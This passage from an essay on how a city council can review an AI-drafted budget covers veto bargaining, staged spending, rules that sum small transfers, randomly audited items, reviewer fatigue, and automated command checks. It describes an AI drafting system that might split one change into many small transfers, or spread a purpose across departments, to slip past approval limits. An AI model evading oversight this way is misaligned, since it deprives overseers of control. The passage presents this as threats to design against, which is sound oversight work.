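The council can do better still if the draft offers a choice of amounts. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who doesn't know exactly what the veto holder wants and can offer her several options at once. A veto leaves policy at 0, and the proposer's ideal is 1. If he has enough reason to fear a veto, his best offer is to let her choose any point between the two.

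Suppose the approver's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the proposer's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 1. His best single offer is two-thirds. She refuses it a third of the time and ends up, on average, a sixth away from her ideal. If he instead lets her choose any outcome from 0 to 1, she always gets her ideal, and his average loss falls from 0.41 to 0.33 because she never refuses. For example, a budget draft that allowed any amount from $10 million to $14 million for road repairs would let the council choose $11 million.

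A proposer gives a vetoer a range of options only because she might refuse. Kartik and colleagues find that the more her aims are likely to match his, the narrower the range he offers, and in some cases he offers only the option he likes best. They give the example of a salesperson who shows wealthier customers fewer products. A council known for approving almost everything could expect few options too, so the procedure should require the mayor's office to offer a range.

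The proposer still decides where the range ends, so a council that wanted to spend $16 million on roads couldn't choose that amount. The model also assumes that the veto holder knows what she wants, unlike the reviewer in the cherry-picking trap, who often can't evaluate the proposal. A range takes longer to debate than a single figure, so it's worth requiring only for a few large items that councillors understand.

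### Timing and small steps

As with preclearance, nothing in the draft takes effect until the council approves it. The drafting system should have no power to pay bills or sign contracts, so that it can't present the council with a commitment already made.

After approval, the city spends in stages where it can. If the budget includes $12 million for a new ticketing system, the treasurer releases $3 million each quarter and the contract lets the city withdraw at the end of any quarter. A council that changes its mind after three months has lost $3 million. Suppliers will charge more for such a contract, and some projects, such as demolitions, can't be done in stages because they are useless half finished.

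New programmes should also expire after a year or two unless the council renews them, so that a hurried mistake doesn't become permanent. But this brings back a harsh fallback, because a programme closes if the council refuses to renew it. Once residents depend on the programme, the mayor's office can tie something unwelcome to its renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit trials better than established services. Each renewal decision also takes up some of a later council's ten hours.

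Splitting a change into small steps is a risk mostly after the vote. Suppose officials may move up to $250,000 between items without asking the council, and the system suggests taking $200,000 from road repairs every month. After 11 months, the $11 million the council chose for road repairs would have shrunk by a fifth. An aggregation rule, which applies the limit to the sum of the transfers, would stop this at the second transfer, when the total reaches $400,000.

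Each request for approval should show the total change since the council adopted the budget. Otherwise, the council might approve a series of small cuts without noticing how much they add up to. Some requests will be about harmless changes. Showing the total works less well if the system spreads one purpose over several departments, since someone has to decide which transfers belong together.

### Spending the ten hours

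Unchanged items continue at last year's amount without a vote, so the city can limit the number of changes to what the council has time to examine.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 16 changed items, 30 minutes each | 480 |
| Two of the 24 unchanged items, chosen at random, 30 minutes each | 60 |
| Declared links, strike-outs and final votes | 60 |

For each of the 16 changes, councillors first write down what they would spend. Then they see the system's figure and two one-page summaries, which together take about four minutes to read. The mayor's office writes one summary. Someone with a reason to object, such as the opposition's staff, writes the other without seeing the first, preferably using another company's AI model. The opposition will exaggerate, and a small city may have to pay someone to write the opposing summary.

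The council draws the two unchanged items after the draft arrives. Ordinary software can show whether their wording or amounts differ from last year's, so councillors look for what a text comparison would miss, such as the same money paying for a different service. If two of the 24 items hide something like this, the council has only a 16 per cent chance of drawing at least one. With so low a chance of detection, the check deters abuse only if the mayor stands to lose a lot if caught. The council could, for example, send back the whole draft when it finds a hidden change, and keep last year's budget until it has examined the rest.

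A city that needs to change 25 items must postpone nine under this limit or find more hours. The limit also gives the mayor's office a reason to merge the 25 changes into 16 items, which would bring back the bundling that separate votes were meant to prevent.

### Who decides what an item is

All of these rules depend on what counts as an item, and the drafter divides the budget into items. An item called "public safety" could contain police overtime, a network of cameras and a new fire engine. The city can reduce this problem by keeping the divisions from last year's accounts and letting any councillor ask for a split. A neutral official would allow the split unless the parts can't work separately, much as Canada's Speaker divides votes on bills.

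The new items should count towards the 16, so the mayor's office would have to withdraw others to make room. That would discourage merging, but it would also let opponents crowd out changes by demanding splits. The official would need the power to refuse frivolous requests, so both sides will want to choose who holds the position.

### Whether fatigue comes back

Sixteen half-hour examinations take a full working day, and Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session. The council can spread the examinations over several evenings and choose the order at random so that the mayor's office can't put the worst item last, but neither measure removes the problem.

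Councillors can also leave some of the checking to software. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its test. Human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, which suggests that a person adds very little to a good automated check.

However, that test was about recognising commands that everyone would agree are dangerous. No automated check can determine whether a city should build a swimming pool, because that depends on what its residents want. Software should handle arithmetic, running totals and comparisons with last year's text, so that the council can spend its time on questions people disagree about.

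### Whether careful cities lose

A city that takes time to review policy drafted by AI may lose an employer to a neighbouring city that signs whatever its system drafts. Anthropic reports that business customers using its automated check submit about 25 per cent more pull requests than other customers, which gives a rough idea of how much stopping for approval slows work. The customers chose whether to use the check, so it may not explain the whole difference.

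This objection is weak for an annual budget, since ten hours is a small part of a year. It is much stronger where a proposer needs an answer every few minutes, and the procedure would not work there in this form. An office could let reversible decisions take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless someone approves them, while still requiring prior approval for anything hard to undo. A national or state government could also impose the same rules on every city, so that no city gained by dropping them.

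### A council that refuses everything

The neutral default protects the council partly by making it easy to refuse. A council that dislikes the mayor could therefore refuse every change, year after year. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, five years of refusals would leave each service with about 14 per cent less in real terms, and the city would never open the new clinic it needs. People may not notice this harm because they cannot identify the patients the clinic would have treated.

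Making refusal more painful would put pressure on the council to agree, but it would also return to the mayor's office the leverage that the default took away. There may be no fallback that prevents both problems. The better choice for a given item depends on which mistake the city can correct more easily. It can usually approve a wrongly refused programme the following year, but it can't restore a demolished building. Requiring the council to publish its reasons for each refusal and vote again within a month on anything urgent would help a little, though it would take some of the council's time.

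The number of planted faults the council finds would be a better measure of its review than how often it refuses. Some guidance on European data protection law also looks at how often reviewers disagree, treating a decision as automated if they almost always agree with the algorithm. But the American judges in Green's survey disagreed often, and usually for the worse. A council that knew the city was counting refusals could also meet any target by rejecting a few harmless items.
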